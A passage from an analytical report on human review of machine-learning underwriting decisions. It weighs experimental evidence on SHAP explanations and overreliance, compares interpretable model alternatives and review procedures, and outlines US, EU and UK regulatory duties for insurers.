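The students' accuracy of about 60% also shows how little they knew about the task. An underwriter looking at an HbA1c result is better able to spot a SHAP value with the wrong sign than a student guessing a stranger's income from five facts.

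Weerts and colleagues cite an experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in which explanations made people better at a different task, predicting a model's output. A validator could use that skill to anticipate where a model will behave strangely. It is less useful to a reviewer, because predicting that the model will decline an applicant doesn't tell the reviewer whether it should.

In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which Weerts and colleagues also describe, people who could see a model's internal workings were worse at detecting its mistakes on unusual cases. Insurers most need a person's judgement on such cases.

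### When the explanation matches the reviewer's beliefs

In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) tested SHAP in a field experiment with counsellors doing their normal jobs at a European public employment agency. The counsellors rate each newly registered person's risk of staying unemployed for a year or more as low, medium or high. An XGBoost model with 95 inputs suggested a rating, which counsellors could keep or override before scoring their confidence from 1 to 5. Counsellors at three job centres also saw the six inputs that SHAP ranked highest, while those at three others saw only the suggested rating.

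The researchers wanted to know whether counsellors were more confident when SHAP explanations included inputs they already considered important. They estimated which inputs counsellors considered important from their final ratings, which depended strongly on age, social benefits and earlier long-term unemployment. The table shows average confidence, calculated from the paper's regression results.

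| Overlap between SHAP's six inputs and the counsellors' beliefs | SHAP not shown | SHAP shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared inputs | 3.88 | 3.63 | −0.25 |
| Four or more shared inputs | 3.73 | 3.77 | +0.03 |

Wan and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The 0.28-point gap between the two differences supports the idea that prior beliefs matter. But nearly all of that gap comes from a loss of confidence when the explanation did not match, since confidence barely rose when it did.

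That result could be helpful or harmful. Some doubt is reasonable if the model relies on inputs that an experienced counsellor considers irrelevant, but it is a mistake if the model has found a real pattern that the counsellor doesn't know about. The experiment measured confidence, not accuracy, so it cannot show which happened more often.

In underwriting, reviewers' prior beliefs would make it hardest to catch errors that the model learned from underwriters, such as the unjustified loading for past depression, because reviewers already expect to see a bar for depression in the SHAP chart.

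The large number of cases makes the statistical evidence look stronger than it is. The six centres registered about 45,000 people during the trial, but the researchers assigned SHAP to whole centres. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so a test based on the assignment of centres cannot give a p-value below 0.05. The paper reports much smaller p-values because it treats individual cases as if each had its own random assignment. Its estimate of the counsellors' beliefs is also flawed because they gave their final ratings after seeing the model's suggestion, and some had also seen SHAP explanations.

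The display itself may have encouraged agreement, because it showed counsellors only the inputs that supported the model's rating. For a high-risk rating, it listed inputs that raised the risk, and for a low-risk rating, it listed inputs that lowered it.

### Trust and responsibility

Researchers can measure overreliance directly by recording what people think before they see a recommendation. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 online participants first judged whether used cars would cost more or less than $15,000, then saw an AI recommendation and could change their answer. Of the 200, 102 also saw SHAP values. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make it wrong in half of the twelve tasks.

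On average, each participant switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. The AI's advice therefore reduced each participant's score by about 0.4 correct answers, which is unsurprising because the advice was no more accurate than a coin toss.

Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations have two opposite effects on whether people follow wrong advice. An explanation makes the AI seem more transparent, which makes people less likely to follow wrong advice. But seeing the AI as transparent also leads people to consider it more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both make them more likely to follow wrong advice. In the statistical model, the direct effect of transparency on harmful switches is −0.26 and the combined effect through trust and responsibility is +0.43, for a total of +0.17.

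This is a plausible account of how reviewers become careless, but the experiment offers little evidence that SHAP values caused the carelessness. The researchers controlled only whether people saw explanations, and measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the tasks. People might have rated the AI as competent because they had often followed it.

The direct comparison between the groups shows a much smaller effect. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which is about 0.3 more harmful switches per person over twelve tasks, with a 95% range from roughly −0.1 to 0.7. Chance could easily produce such a difference. The paper's path coefficients imply an even smaller effect through transparency, of about 0.1 harmful switches per person.

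Responsibility may also affect insurance underwriters differently from the online participants, who had little to lose from a wrong car price and received no feedback. An underwriter may have to defend a refusal to the applicant, a manager or a regulator, which gives a stronger reason to check the model's recommendation. But underwriters may also hesitate to override the model, because they then can't point to its recommendation if the decision goes wrong.

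### Data errors and logic errors

Explanations can help people find one kind of error but make another harder to find. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested this on 8,860 UK adults in research for the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator. Each participant judged whether five credit decisions made by a small decision tree were correct, and three were wrong.

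The control group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, next to the averages for past applicants. Another group saw a features-based explanation, which listed only the inputs the algorithm used, with their importance and direction. This information is similar to SHAP values, but in a table instead of a chart. A third group saw a combination of the two, and a fourth saw the combination plus the exact rule behind the decision. The table shows what percentage of the control group judged each decision correctly, and how many percentage points the other groups differed from it.

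| Credit decision | Control | Features-based | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct rejection | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejection based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Rejection that relied too much on one input | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Rejection that ignored a relevant input | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

In the case with wrong data, the explanation mentioned a debt-collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. Anyone who compared the two could find the mistake, and the features-based explanation helped slightly. In the other wrong decisions, the data was correct but the algorithm's logic was poor. It rejected one applicant because of debt-collection accounts, despite an income of £180,000, and rejected another without considering an income of £280,000. People who saw the features-based explanation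 were less likely to object to these decisions.

People who saw the features-based explanation were also more likely to feel able to challenge a wrong decision (78%, compared with 72% of the control group). They were 18 points better at naming the algorithm's most important input, but they accepted more of its bad decisions.

Belton and colleagues suggest that explaining the algorithm's logic leads people to check whether it followed that logic instead of whether the logic makes sense. One result fits this idea. When the combined explanation also included the exact rule, the share of people who noticed the excessive reliance on one input fell from 71% to 59%. They present the idea as a hypothesis because they did not design the experiment to test it.

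Part of the effect has a simpler explanation. All the groups could see the applicant's income in the profile, but only the control group's explanation listed inputs that the algorithm had ignored. It drew attention to the applicant's £280,000 income by showing it beside the average for past applicants. The features-based explanation omitted income, just as a SHAP display omits important facts that are not among the model's inputs, such as a pending biopsy.

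The participants were consumers who imagined themselves as the applicant, while underwriters judge other people's applications. Training should make underwriters better at recognising poor medical logic. But they also spend much of their time applying rating manuals, so they may be even more inclined than the participants to check that a rule was followed.

### How the design changes the answer

The five credit decisions had equal weight, so wrong decisions made up 60% of each participant's score. With this weighting, the control group scored 82% and the features-based group 79%. In live work, most decisions would be correct. If 10% were wrong, split equally among the three kinds of error, the control group would score about 92.8% and the features-based group about 93.2%.

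The new order of the groups means little, because it depends on a one-point difference for correct decisions that could be due to chance. But the features-based group's three-point disadvantage has gone. An insurer that looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the explanation was harmless, even though people in that group still miss more of the logic errors.

Belton and colleagues compared explanations with one another, so their experiment does not show whether a features-based explanation is better than none. In the student experiments, the comparison screen already included the model's score. Those results show what SHAP adds to a score, not how people would have decided with the data alone. If the score had led people towards a wrong answer, an explanation that partly corrected them would look like an improvement, although they might have done better without the model.

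Experiments also differ in how well people can tell that a recommendation is wrong. Participants had little to check the car prices against, while the false debt-collection account contradicted information on the same screen. An explanation can point to a contradiction only if the reviewer has access to both conflicting pieces of information. This may be one reason the features-based explanation helped people catch only the data error among the three credit errors.

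### The cost of checking

A reviewer who distrusts a recommendation still has to spend time finding out whether it is wrong. In the credit experiment, 92% to 94% of consumers caught the data error, which they could find with a glance at the profile. In underwriting, the correct value might be on page 40 of a doctor's report, so reviewers would probably catch such errors less often.

Suppose a full check of a file takes 15 minutes and always finds any error. In the earlier example based on the Lloyd's test set, the model recommended 160 declines, 29 of them wrongly. The explanation looked odd in 13 files, including 6 of the 29 wrong ones.

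| Files checked | Time | Errors found | Time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 160 | 40 hours | 29 | 83 minutes |
| The 13 with odd explanations | 3.25 hours | 6 | 33 minutes |

Checking only the odd files finds errors more than twice as efficiently but leaves 23 wrongful declines in place. The time saved would appeal to busy reviewers and improve productivity figures. The insurer catches six more errors than before if its reviewers used to accept every recommendation, but misses 23 more if they used to read every file.

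Matschak and colleagues point out that people have a reason to save effort when they make many similar decisions that each carry little risk for them. Underwriting is also repetitive, although a wrong refusal can be serious for the applicant. Reviewers who rarely find errors have less and less reason to keep checking. In the fraud experiment, participants became faster with practice but not more accurate.

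### Actuaries and underwriters

In *Situation Awareness-Based Evaluation Framework for Quality of Machine Learning Explanations*, a thesis at the University of Technology Sydney, Wu (2024) recruited 40 actuarial professionals as volunteers to look at explanations of a model that predicts the number of motor liability claims. A questionnaire covered two levels of what psychologists call situation awareness. The first is noticing the relevant facts, such as which inputs contribute most to the predicted claims, and the second is understanding them, for instance by judging whether the model agrees with what the industry knows about drivers.

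All 40 people saw established explanation methods first and SHAP charts afterwards. Wu used a single group because there were too few volunteers for a control group, and because actuaries normally try a new technique after the usual ones. The drawback is that any improvement could come from more time with the model. A person who has already studied two charts of the same data should understand a third one better, whatever method produced it.

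The model was a generalised linear model, a kind of regression that actuaries use routinely and can read without SHAP. An explanation adds less to such a model than to one made of hundreds of boosted trees with interactions. Actuaries also set prices for whole groups of customers, while underwriters decide about one applicant at a time. The questionnaire was about understanding the model, and the credit experiment shows that understanding can improve while people become worse at challenging wrong decisions.

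None of these six studies recruited underwriters to review recommendations on medical files. Underwriters could get more from SHAP than students or consumers did, because they know whether most medical inputs should raise or lower the risk. They could also be more easily reassured, because the model learned from decisions by people with the same training. To find out which effect is stronger, an insurer could give its underwriters old files for which it has fuller medical evidence, show SHAP values on a random half, and count the errors they fix and add. The files would need to include errors caused by wrong data, poor logic and facts missing from the model's inputs, in roughly the same proportions as in live work.

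## Ways to make human review catch more errors

To help reviewers catch more errors, an insurer can change the model, the screen or the review procedure. Most of the evidence comes from motor pricing, credit and content moderation, so an insurer would have to test any change on its own underwriters.

### Models that people can read

A generalised linear model (GLM) multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. A link function relates this sum to the prediction. Logistic regression is a GLM in which the sum is the log-odds. Models that predict the number of claims usually use a log link, so the prediction is e raised to the power of the sum.

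*Interpretable Boosted GLM* (Gawłowski and Wang, 2025) fitted a generalized linear model (GLM) to French motor policies. The coefficient for a driver's bonus-malus score, which reflects past claims, was 0.0156. If a clerk entered 50 instead of 60, correcting the entry would multiply the predicted number of claims by e^0.156, or about 1.17, whatever the other inputs were. A reviewer can work this out without a SHAP chart. The drawback is that a GLM is linear by default, so an actuary has to add every curve and interaction by hand.

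An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns the curves itself. Schwartz and colleagues describe how it fits a small tree to the current errors using one input, then another tree using the next input, and keeps going round all the inputs, sometimes for as many as ten thousand rounds. Since each tree uses only one input, the trees for BMI add up to a single curve. The score is

F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

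where β₀ is a constant and each f is the curve for one input. A reviewer who finds that an applicant's BMI is 26.8 instead of 33.3 can read both values off the curve, and the difference is exactly how much the score changes. Developers can also add terms for pairs of inputs and draw each one as a coloured grid. The pneumonia model in which doctors spotted the reversed effect of asthma belonged to the same family.

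Interactions make an EBM harder to read. In the credit model of Schwartz and colleagues, the grid for income and loan size seemed to show that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default, which they call contrary to basic financial reasoning. But the grid shows only an adjustment to the separate curves for income and loan size. Both curves looked sensible, so the total effect may have been sensible too. If specialists can misread such a grid, a busy underwriter can too. Adding nine interactions to this model improved one accuracy measure by at most 0.4%, so they were hardly worth having.

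### Constraints on the direction of an effect

An insurer can also keep boosted trees but add monotonic constraints, which prevent the score from falling as a chosen input rises. While growing each tree, the algorithm rejects splits that would break a constraint. If a constraint covers previous heart attacks, having had one can never lower an applicant's decline score, and an applicant who has had one can never get a negative interventional SHAP value for it.

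XGBoost offers monotonic constraints, and Gawłowski and Wang list them among its practical advantages but don't report how they affect accuracy. The constraints take little extra computation, but someone has to choose them. HbA1c is a reasonable candidate if the insurer handles abnormally low results separately, but BMI is not, because being severely underweight is also dangerous.

A constraint can also hide a fault in the data. If an insurer accepted only the healthiest heart-attack survivors, an unconstrained model might show a negative bar for a past heart attack, which would alert the validator. A constrained model would show a bar of zero, and the heart attack would still count for too little. Another input, such as a prescription that most survivors take, might also pick up the negative effect. A validator should train the model without constraints first and investigate any effect in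 the wrong direction.

Constraints work best on a model with a single score, because with 19 rating classes, a higher score for "decline" does not guarantee a higher probability of a decline.

### A linear model corrected by boosted trees

Gawłowski and Wang's own proposal, the Interpretable Boosted Linear Model (IBLM), combines a GLM with boosted trees. They fit the GLM first and then train XGBoost to predict its errors. SHAP divides XGBoost's correction among the inputs. Dividing each SHAP value by the policyholder's value for that input turns it into a correction to the GLM's coefficient:

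corrected coefficient = β_j + φ_j / x_j

where β_j is the GLM's coefficient, φ_j the SHAP value and x_j the input's value.

One of their examples is a 61-year-old driver with a two-year-old car. The GLM's coefficient for the car's age is −0.0601 and the correction is −0.2940, which add up to −0.3541. Multiplying this by two years gives −0.71, which roughly halves the predicted number of claims. The GLM alone would reduce it by 11%. With the corrections to all the inputs, the prediction falls from 0.294 claims to 0.111. Gawłowski and Wang say the correction goes in the right direction because the driver made no claim. This is weak evidence, since the average is about one claim per ten years of cover and most drivers make none.

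The results for the whole test set are more informative. The table also shows Schwartz and colleagues' results for loans.

| Data | Measure | Linear model | XGBoost | Readable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French motor policies | Improvement over predicting the average for everyone | 4.15% | 12.74% | 12.12% (IBLM) |
| Lending Club loans | Chance of ranking a defaulter above a non-defaulter | 66.5% | 66.9% | 67.4% (EBM) |

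In the motor data, IBLM kept nearly all of XGBoost's advantage over the GLM. That advantage is probably exaggerated, because the GLM had very little preparation. Gawłowski and Wang's charts suggest splitting driver age into three ranges, which many actuaries would do anyway. In the loan data, the three models performed almost equally well, though Schwartz and colleagues did not tune them extensively. Neither result shows how the models would compare on medical files.

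IBLM is less readable than it looks. The corrected coefficient of −0.3541 applies only to this driver with this car. If the car were five years old, the correction would be different, so a reviewer cannot use the coefficient to predict the effect of changing an entry. When an input is zero, its contribution is zero whatever the coefficient, so for yes-or-no inputs IBLM moves the correction into the constant. Most applicants have few of the conditions on a health form, so much of the explanation could end up in the constant, which is not tied to any condition.

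Its most useful feature for an insurer may be the cap on corrections. The insurer chooses a limit, such as 20%, and the boosted trees can change the GLM's prediction by at most that much, apart from a small rescaling that keeps the average correction at 1. With a 20% limit, the prediction for the 61-year-old driver would fall to about 0.235 instead of 0.111. A tighter limit makes the model more predictable but less accurate, and a limit of zero leaves only the GLM. The insurer can also send the cases with the largest corrections to a reviewer, since the two models disagree most on these cases.

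### Replacing boosted trees or keeping them

The best-known case for interpretable models is Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which argues for choosing a model that people can read in the first place. SHAP's weaknesses support this view. Its bars depend on how the software fills in unknown inputs, and they do not show how the model's output would change if a reviewer corrected an entry. The reviewer can see that change directly in a GLM or an EBM without interactions.

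The reason to keep boosted trees is that they may be more accurate, particularly where conditions make each other worse. In *From Explaining to Enabling*, Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026) also think insurers are unlikely to replace validated, better-performing pricing models just to communicate with policyholders.

A slightly less accurate model could be worth using if it made human review better. Suppose a readable model were one percentage point less accurate than the boosted Lloyd's model. It would make about 439 errors on the 2,206 test cases instead of 417. If people reviewed every case and caught half of the boosted model's errors, they would have to catch 52.5% of the readable model's errors to leave the same number uncorrected. If the readable model were five points less accurate, they would have to catch about 60%. Both figures assume that reviewers would overturn no more correct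 recommendations than they would with the boosted model.

However, a readable model may not raise the catch rate. In the credit experiment for the UK regulator, people who also saw the exact rule were less likely to notice that it relied too much on one input. A readable model also can't supply a missing biopsy result or remove a bias that reviewers share. It most clearly helps the validator, who can inspect every curve before the model goes live. An insurer should train an EBM on the same files as its boosted trees and compare the two models on the errors that matter most, such as wrongful declines. If the difference is small, the insurer has little reason to prefer the boosted trees, which need SHAP.

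### Showing what would change the decision

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the decision. To find them, the software searches for the inputs closest to the applicant's that produce a different result. Fernandes Machado and Huang use the idea to advise insurance customers who want a lower premium. They require each recommendation to be valid (the model predicts a low enough risk), actionable (it changes only what the customer can change) and reliable (the actual outcome is also likely to meet the target).

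They check reliability with conformal prediction, which puts a range around each prediction. The software compares predictions with actual outcomes in data that was not used to train the model. It then makes the ranges wide enough to contain the actual outcome for at least a chosen share of people, such as 80%. A recommendation passes if the top of its range is no higher than the target. The table shows their results for a driver with a predicted claim frequency of 22% and a target of 20%.

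| Change | Predicted frequency | Top of the 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 39% |
| No extreme acceleration | 18% | 35% |
| No extreme acceleration or braking | 12% | 24% |
| No extreme braking or rush-hour driving | 10% | 20% |
| No extreme acceleration or braking, rush-hour driving mostly in the morning | 7% | 18% |

Only the last two changes pass the reliability check. Across 1,000 drivers in this synthetic dataset, only 0.2% to 3.8% of the recommendations from four search methods passed. Those that passed changed 2.7 inputs on average, compared with 1.4 for those chosen without the check. In the second dataset, 57,832 real flood claims from Florida, the model's predictions were so uncertain that the full check was unworkable, and the search methods could only favour recommendations with lower ranges.

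At the 80% level, the check guarantees only that people who pass it but miss the target make up at most 20% of all policyholders. If half of all policyholders pass, at least 60% of those who pass must meet the target, but if only a fifth pass, all of them could miss it. The guarantee also does not cover the profile that the search selects, because the search picks profiles for their low predictions rather than at random. Nor does it show that the recommended change would lower risk.

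Fernandes Machado and Huang designed their explanations for customers and did not test them on people. They point out that SHAP's list for one flood policyholder included the building's age, which the owner can't change. A reviewer would still want to see it, because the recorded age might be wrong.

However, they found that the flood model predicted a smaller benefit from raising a building than from moving some of its contents upstairs. They suspect that the training data had too few raised buildings (14%). A validator could find similar faults in an underwriting model by searching for counterfactuals.

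A reviewer's screen should test changes that might correct a mistake, even if the applicant couldn't make them. In this hypothetical example, the model recommends declining any application that scores above 0.

| Entry changed | Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | Decline |
| HbA1c from 8.1% to 6.1% | −0.2 | Cover with a loading |
| BMI from 36 to 29 | 0.6 | Decline |
| Blood pressure from 158 to 138 mmHg | 1.1 | Decline |
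| BMI and blood pressure together | −0.1 | Cover with a loading |

The reviewer should check the HbA1c report first, because an error there would be enough to change the recommendation. The screen determines this by rerunning the model with changed inputs, since SHAP values don't show what the model would recommend if an input were different. Testing every pair of 20 inputs takes 190 reruns, which requires little computation for a boosted-tree model. Showing all the results would overwhelm the reviewer, so the screen should list only the changes that alter the recommendation.

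### Easier checking and warnings about unusual applicants

A reviewer who knows which input to check still has to find its source. A link beside each input could open the medical report at the page it came from, with the surrounding sentences and the patient's name visible. The reviewer could then notice that a diabetes diagnosis refers to the applicant's father, or that a test result belongs to another patient.

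There is indirect evidence that linking each value to its source in the file would help. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task unaided. If finding one value takes three minutes without a link and 20 seconds with one, checking five values takes under two minutes instead of 15. To create the links, the insurer has to store the location of every value when it extracts the data, which may be expensive for scanned records. Links also don't help reviewers find a diagnosis that the software missed, and may discourage them from reading the rest of the file.

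Software can also warn reviewers that an applicant is unusual, even if every entry in the file is correct. The simplest warning flags values outside the range of the training data. Reviewers would ignore the flags if there were too many. For example, if the software flagged the most extreme 1% of values for each of 100 unrelated inputs, about 63% of files would have at least one flag.

A single measure of similarity avoids this. Fernandes Machado and Huang use the Gower distance, which scales the difference in each input to between 0 and 1 and averages the results. But a rare condition may barely change the average. With 100 inputs, a 24-year-old with a kidney transplant could be only 0.01 away from a 24-year-old without one. Underwriters would have to give more weight to serious conditions.

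The screen could also show the most similar past cases and their outcomes. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) calculated how much different explanations could help an ideal decision-maker who had no other information about a patient. In their example with hospital records and chest X-rays, similar past cases were more informative than SHAP values, but much less so than the patient's own data. If the most similar cases to a 24-year-old with a transplant were 50-year-old transplant patients, the reviewer could also see that the model had few comparable cases to learn from.

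### Evidence for and against each option

Showing reviewers one recommendation and the reasons for it encourages them to agree. Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which the software shows evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the person. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network and had to choose the law that each post broke.

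One group saw a single law suggested by AI with a short reason, another saw AI-generated arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no AI help. Each person in the two AI groups received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct choice when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
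| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point gain when the AI was wrong is large. The 4.7-point loss when it was right could be due to chance, but the experiment could not rule out a loss of more than five points. If both figures are accurate, the arguments improve overall accuracy when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. The Lloyd's model disagreed with underwriters in 19% of its test cases, but nobody knows whether underwriters would respond like these participants.

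The benefit was greatest when the wrong suggestion was close to the right one and much smaller when it was irrelevant. This is encouraging for underwriting, where a model often picks a neighbouring loading. But the two screens differed in more than the arguments. Only one highlighted a suggestion, and removing that suggestion might have produced much of the gain. The main accuracy comparisons also leave out the group without AI, so they do not show whether the arguments were better than no help.

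People who saw the arguments did not write better reasons for their reports, so an insurer that needs a written justification for each decision should not expect this display to improve it.

In underwriting, SHAP values that compare two rating classes could supply some of the arguments. The screen should also have space for evidence in the file that the model does not use, such as the pending biopsy, which would otherwise appear on neither side.

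### Letting reviewers ask questions

A chatbot could answer a reviewer's questions about the model. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot with a fixed list of questions and answers. The 42 participants predicted bicycle rentals with help from an EBM that the researchers had deliberately weakened by training it on less data. All participants saw the model's curves and practised on 16 cases with feedback. They then made new predictions without the chatbot or the list.

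| | Chatbot | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error (rentals) | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% |
| Weak areas of the model identified | 34% | 31% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The true difference in identifying weak areas could be anywhere from about 7 points in favour of the fixed answers to 13 points in favour of the chatbot, based on Kruschel and colleagues' test statistics. That range is too wide to justify their expectation that a much larger sample would not change the result.

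Both groups made smaller errors than the model, whose average error was 120.6. There was no group without help, so this advantage may have come from the feedback or from common sense about cycling. Participants used the assistance only modestly, even though they spent an average of 74 minutes on the experiment. An underwriter with a queue of files would probably ask even fewer questions. Since language models can also invent medical details, a short list of fixed answers is a safer starting point.

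### Judging before seeing the recommendation

If reviewers record their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, the recommendation cannot influence it. Researchers call this and similar interruptions cognitive forcing. In one-off decisions, these methods have reduced uncritical acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations have, according to *AI Watchdog*. But it cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such methods did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They were least effective for people who do not enjoy thinking hard.

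People may also dislike the extra effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people often found the designs that reduced overreliance the most to be frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

The main drawback in underwriting is the extra time, because the reviewer has to underwrite the whole case. An insurer could limit the method to a random sample. If an ordinary review takes 5 minutes and an independent decision takes 15, using the method on one file in ten raises the average review time from 5 minutes to 6. New underwriters would practice deciding cases alone, and the insurer would get decisions that the model had not influenced, which make better training data for the model's next version.

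Reviewers may become attached to their first answer and reject a correct recommendation. A reasonable safeguard is to ask them for a reason whenever their first answer differs from the recommendation, whichever one they finally choose.

### Choosing files, readers and time limits

An insurer can't have every file reviewed carefully, so it could send reviewers the cases in which the model is least certain. Suppose, as an invented example, that the least certain 30% of the Lloyd's test cases contained 60% of the errors. Reviewers would see 662 files, of which about 250, or 38%, would have a wrong recommendation. The other 1,544 files would contain about 167 errors and would go unreviewed.

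The insurer should measure uncertainty on files that the model has not seen. The Lloyd's model partly memorised its training cases, so its probabilities for those cases would make it look far too reliable. A model can also be wrong about an unusual applicant even when its probability is high, so reviewers should also see unusual applicants and a random sample of high-confidence recommendations.

A second reader can catch errors that the first one misses. If each of two readers catches 60% of errors and their results are independent, at least one of them catches 84%. But some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose each reader catches 90% of the easy half and 30% of the hard half. Each still catches 60% overall, but together they catch only 75%. Two underwriters with the same training may miss even more of the same errors.

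Second readers also object to some correct recommendations. If each reader wrongly objects to 10% of them, and their objections are independent, 19% get at least one objection, and someone has to settle any disagreement. The second reader should not see the first one's decision. A second reading roughly doubles the cost of review, so the insurer might use it only for recommended declines and large loadings.

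All these measures fail if reviewers have no time for them. An underwriter who spends 12 minutes on each file can review 40 files in eight hours. Adding two minutes per file reduces that to 34. If the insurer still expects 40, reviewers will probably check less. Time targets should depend on the length of the file, and reviewers should be able to exceed them without penalty when they find a contradiction.

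### A test with planted errors

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation calculated from the inputs and the prediction cannot help a perfectly rational decision-maker who already has both and knows how they relate to the outcome. SHAP values can help real reviewers only by making this information easier to use. The insurer therefore has to measure how seeing SHAP values changes reviewers' decisions.

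It can do this by planting known errors in some of its old files with fuller medical evidence:

- For a data error, it changes an entry but leaves the original document intact, then recalculates the score and the SHAP values.
- For a missing fact, it adds a letter about something that the model does not use, such as a pending biopsy.
- For a logic error, it uses a real case in which the model's recommendation contradicts the medical evidence.

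Each reviewer should see SHAP values on a random half of the files, and each file should go to some reviewers with SHAP values and to others without them. Otherwise, a difference between reviewers or files could look like an effect of showing the values. The insurer should tell reviewers that some files are tests, but not which ones, and make sure that no test decision reaches a real applicant.

Another group of files could omit the model's recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compared a judge's bail decisions with and without recommendations from a risk assessment. The recommendations did not significantly improve the decisions, and the judge did not necessarily override the ones that were wrong. An insurer that tests only SHAP explanations would miss a similar problem with its model's recommendations.

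The number of planted errors determines how precise the result is. Suppose reviewers catch about 60% of them and the insurer wants to estimate this rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the results are independent, the number of errors it needs is

n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92.2

which rounds up to 93. If only one file in ten contains an error, the test needs 930 files, or about 233 hours of work at 15 minutes per file.

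The results are not independent if some reviewers are better than others. Ten errors reviewed by one person then provide less information than ten errors reviewed by ten people. To allow for this, the insurer multiplies n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of planted errors per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between results from the same reviewer. With ten errors each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The insurer needs 176 planted errors and 18 reviewers.

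Comparing catch rates with and without SHAP requires a larger sample of errors than estimating one rate. To measure the difference to within 10 points when both rates are near 60%, the insurer needs about 185 errors with SHAP and 185 without it, even if all the results are independent. At one error in ten files, reviewers would have to read 3,700 files, which would take 925 hours. Planting errors in a quarter of the files would cut the time to 370 hours, but reviewers might notice the extra errors and become more careful than usual. Several insurers could share the work if their models and files were similar enough.

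The insurer has to count the correct recommendations that reviewers overturn as well as the errors they catch. Suppose the test gives these results:

| | Without SHAP | With SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 60% | 70% |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 4% | 6% |

In 1,000 live files with 100 wrong recommendations, reviewers with SHAP would catch 10 more errors but overturn 18 more correct recommendations. The override rate, which also interests regulators, would rise from 9.6% to 12.4%, but that rise would not show whether decisions had improved. SHAP would be worth showing only if missing an error did at least 1.8 times as much harm as overturning a correct recommendation. The insurer should set its own ratio of these harms before it sees the results, because afterwards it could choose one that favours the display it has already bought.

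## What insurance and data-protection rules require

An insurer that has tested a SHAP display on its underwriters must still check whether the display meets the insurer's legal duties. None of the main American, EU or British rules requires SHAP, and a SHAP chart alone doesn't satisfy any of them. The same chart often has to serve three duties. The insurer may have to give an applicant reasons for refusing cover or charging a higher premium. It may have to show an examiner, who inspects insurers for the regulator, how it controls its models. Where the law relies on human review, the insurer must also enable the reviewer to change the result.

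### Whom the rules bind

American states regulate insurance themselves but often start from common texts written by NAIC. One of these, the *Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (NAIC, 2023), explains how existing insurance law applies to AI and calls for insurers to keep a written programme for managing it. The bulletin takes effect only in states that adopt it, and roughly half had done so by autumn 2026, according to Mondaq. NAIC has since been preparing the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of optional questions for examiners.

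| Rule | Whom it binds | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NAIC Model Bulletin | Insurers in states that have adopted it | In use |
| NAIC Supplement | No insurer directly, but examiners can put its questions to insurers | Version 7.0 circulated as a draft |
| New York Circular Letter No. 7 | Insurers authorised in New York, health maintenance organisations and some similar bodies | In use since July 2024 |
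| Colorado governance regulation | Life insurers that use external consumer data; car and health insurers since 2025 | In force since November 2023 |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Any US insurer that acts on a consumer report | In force |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that process personal data in the EU | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Developers and users of AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
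| EIOPA's 2025 opinion on AI | National insurance supervisors | In use |

It is unclear whether NAIC has adopted the Supplement. Its working group planned to present Version 7.0 for adoption at the autumn meeting, held in Dallas from 14 to 17 November according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026). Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) is dated 18 November but describes adoption as a plan and reports no vote. It may have been written before the meeting. Insurers should treat Version 7.0 as a draft until NAIC confirms a vote.

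A vote would have a limited effect because the Supplement is not a certification, a rating system or a new law, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*. Twelve states have been testing earlier versions since March 2026, some of them in live examinations, so insurers there have already had to answer similar questions.

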